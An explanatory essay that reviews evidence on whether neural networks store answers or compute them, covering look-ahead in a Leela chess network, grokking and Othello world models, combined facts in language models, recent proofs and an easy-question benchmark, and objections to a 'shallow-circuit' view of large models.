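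In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, it played versions of a related program that supports the variant and came last, though it won 107 of 500 games. It did better with Black, winning 76 games, even though Black has to capture every white piece instead of giving checkmate.

Cunningham claims that unfamiliarity reduces models' performance more than people's, so the results against Lichess opponents are more relevant. The network's rating there was 1550 in standard chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde. It seems to have lost little relative to its opponents in Chess960, perhaps because people also depend on memorised openings. In Horde, it was better than only 8.4 per cent of players. However, the opponents included bots, and this was a chess network, not a language model.

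### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for planning inside a Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They ran the network without its usual search. It processes the board in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each square. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one didn't.

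In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on the square where the rook will land. Jenner and colleagues tested this by swapping activations.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
2. Change a detail of the board that matters to the solution, such as a single piece, and record the activations for the altered board.
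3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

Replacing the activations for the square of the player's next move had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to reducing a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing the activations for other squares had a much smaller effect, except for the altered square and the one where the first move lands. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move to that of the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect equivalent to cutting a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. They could also read the player's next move from the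 activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

Looking up a move in a table of finished answers would not require representing a later move in this way. But the experiments cover only puzzles chosen because they probably require look-ahead, and examine only one line of play for a couple of moves. They don't show that the network compares many lines as a chess engine does, or that it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

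The network can also reach the right answer in an earlier layer and still output a wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles that it solved in an earlier layer but got wrong in the end. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. In 68.3 per cent of them, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

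Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the result of the look-ahead. When they changed the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. The network's knowledge also seems fragmented. A separate output, which estimates who will win, rated the correct move above the network's chosen move in 97 per cent of these puzzles.

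*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. White had a checkmate in one move, which a one-move search would have found, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The network appeared to assess the candidate moves in parallel and give too much weight to a defensive consideration.

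### General procedures and combined facts

Some small networks learn general procedures. In a 2023 study, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one on addition that wraps around after 112, like a clock with 113 hours. At first it got the training sums right and most others wrong. Much later, it quite suddenly began to get new sums right too. The researchers found that it used a method that turns addition into rotation around a circle. The blog post *induction heads* (2025) describes a similar transition in a network learning to copy sequences. As copying started to work beyond the training data, the format of one layer's output suddenly matched the format another layer read.

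Other networks build models of a game. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network like those used for language on records of Othello games and found a representation of the board inside it. When they edited this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the edited board. Sandmann and colleagues also cite two studies that found planning in networks trained to play Sokoban, the warehouse puzzle.

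A useful test of whether a large language model computes an answer is whether it combines facts to reach it. A model that correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas could have stored the whole answer, or it could first retrieve "Texas" and then the capital of Texas. Researchers can check by replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the model was using the intermediate step.

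Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* describes how the AI company Anthropic traced circuits for complex behaviours in large models, and concludes that such a model isn't just a giant lookup table. This is a good argument against the view that models store their outputs, but a weaker one against the view that they follow narrow rules, because each step in a chain of facts can itself be a lookup.

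### Open problems and easy questions

In 2026, AI systems helped to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean.

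Cunningham's allowance covers only tasks that are easy to split into common ones, so showing that these proofs combine familiar steps would not be enough to defend the similarity claim. Finding the right steps was presumably the main difficulty, since mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for so long. If there are 100 familiar moves to choose from at each step, there are 10^40 possible 20-step arguments.

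The model may not have to find the sequence in one attempt. If it can make many and a proof checker rejects the bad ones, some of the search happens outside the network. The network could then contribute something closer to narrow rules, as Leela's network does when it suggests moves to a search. So the proofs are strong evidence against stored answers, and against the similarity claim as Cunningham words it, but weaker evidence against the shallow-circuit view.

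Kelly and colleagues' benchmark tests these systems on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8 per cent.

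Several details suggest that these failures aren't gaps in a table. Given several tries, each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every family, whereas a model with a missing entry should fail every time. The stricter scoring also accounts for some of the drop, since a model that errs at random on 3 per cent of questions gets four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. And 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so many of the errors may come from misreading the picture. The benchmark also builds its families around questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

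Earlier models had more trouble with altered tasks. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) describes a study that tested models on common tasks and variations of them, and concluded that the models reasoned less well than they appeared to.

### What would count against the similarity claim

The similarity claim is testable only if someone defines "sufficiently similar" in advance. Otherwise a defender can find a similar training task after every success and blame every failure on the task being rare. The claim would then fit any result, just as Dewey's utility function fits any table. Allowing tasks to be split makes this worse, because every computation splits into very common steps, such as reading one symbol and writing another.

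Cunningham's comparison with people makes a better test. Suppose people solve 80 per cent of a set of familiar problems and 70 per cent of an altered set. A model whose score fell from 90 to 40 per cent would support the claim. A fall from 90 to 85 per cent would count against it, provided that the alterations weren't in the model's training data or covered by a list of common subtasks drawn up beforehand.

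Such a test needs careful controls. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* that many behavioural tests let models generalise in several ways at once. For example, a model that has seen 3 + 5 = 8 and ignores the order of the numbers can answer 5 + 3 without having learned to add.

Whether a task is too rare to learn also depends on the model's size. According to The Decoder's *researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*, a model with a billion parameters learned from every training step that included a rare task, while in a model with 20 million parameters, noise from the other tasks drowned out the signal. A similarity threshold that fits one model may therefore be wrong for a larger one.

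Failures on long tasks are weak evidence about whether a model stores answers or computes them. If a task has 20 parts, each with a 98 per cent chance of being familiar to the model, there is a 67 per cent chance that all of them are familiar. If every part is familiar but the model makes errors on 2 per cent of them, its chance of completing the task correctly is also 67 per cent. *A model of errors in transformers* gives the second kind of explanation for mistakes in arithmetic and similar tasks, attributing them to small errors in the model's attention mechanism that add up until they cross a threshold. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a model repeat one very common step many times. If its accuracy still falls as the number of repetitions grows, unfamiliar parts aren't the cause.

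Cunningham also notes that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and suggests this is because companies train on similar data. Differences in the models' general ability would produce the same correlation.

### Objections to the shallow-circuit view

One objection to the shallow-circuit view concerns the number of circuits, since a quadrillion circuits in a trillion parameters would be 1,000 per parameter. Critics replied that the difficulty is fitting the circuits into the weights, not fitting the information into the neurons. *Circuits in Superposition* likewise states that a network can't implement more distinct operations than its parameter space has dimensions, which here would be a trillion. The forum author's quadrillion was only an upper limit on the number of circuits, and circuits could share operations, but the limit of a trillion on the operations themselves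 is much tighter.

Another objection is that a model made of shallow circuits need not be shallow itself. Logic gates are extremely simple, yet enough of them can carry out any computation with inputs of a fixed size. If a model can freely combine its circuits, we can infer little about what it can do from the fact that each one is shallow. The objection also weakens the author's suggestion that safety training could make a model safe by checking circuits one at a time, because harmless circuits might combine to produce harmful behaviour. One critic asked what it would mean for a circuit that does addition to be aligned.

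The author had also argued that a language model can carry little information from one step to the next, because each token it writes conveys only about ten bits. Critics pointed out that the model can also use the activations it computed for earlier tokens. If it makes a decision in an early layer, higher layers can read that decision when processing later tokens, even if the decision never appears in the text. However, information can move only to higher layers this way, so in a model with about 100 layers, a chain of such steps can't be longer than about 100 unless the model writes something down.

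Written reasoning removes this limit. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs through its layers 1,000 times, which allows a chain of up to 100,000 layers. Chapman's block-copying program shows how much a small circuit can do when it has memory and runs repeatedly. Similarly, a model could carry out a general procedure by applying narrow rules to its own notes. The forum author admitted that they hadn't worked out how written reasoning affects the theory, and thought it might make the question moot.

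Humanity's First Exam offers some indirect evidence that written reasoning matters. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far more with text and symbols than with pictures. This makes sense if reasoning lets a model carry out procedures too long for a single pass but can't recover details the model missed in the picture.
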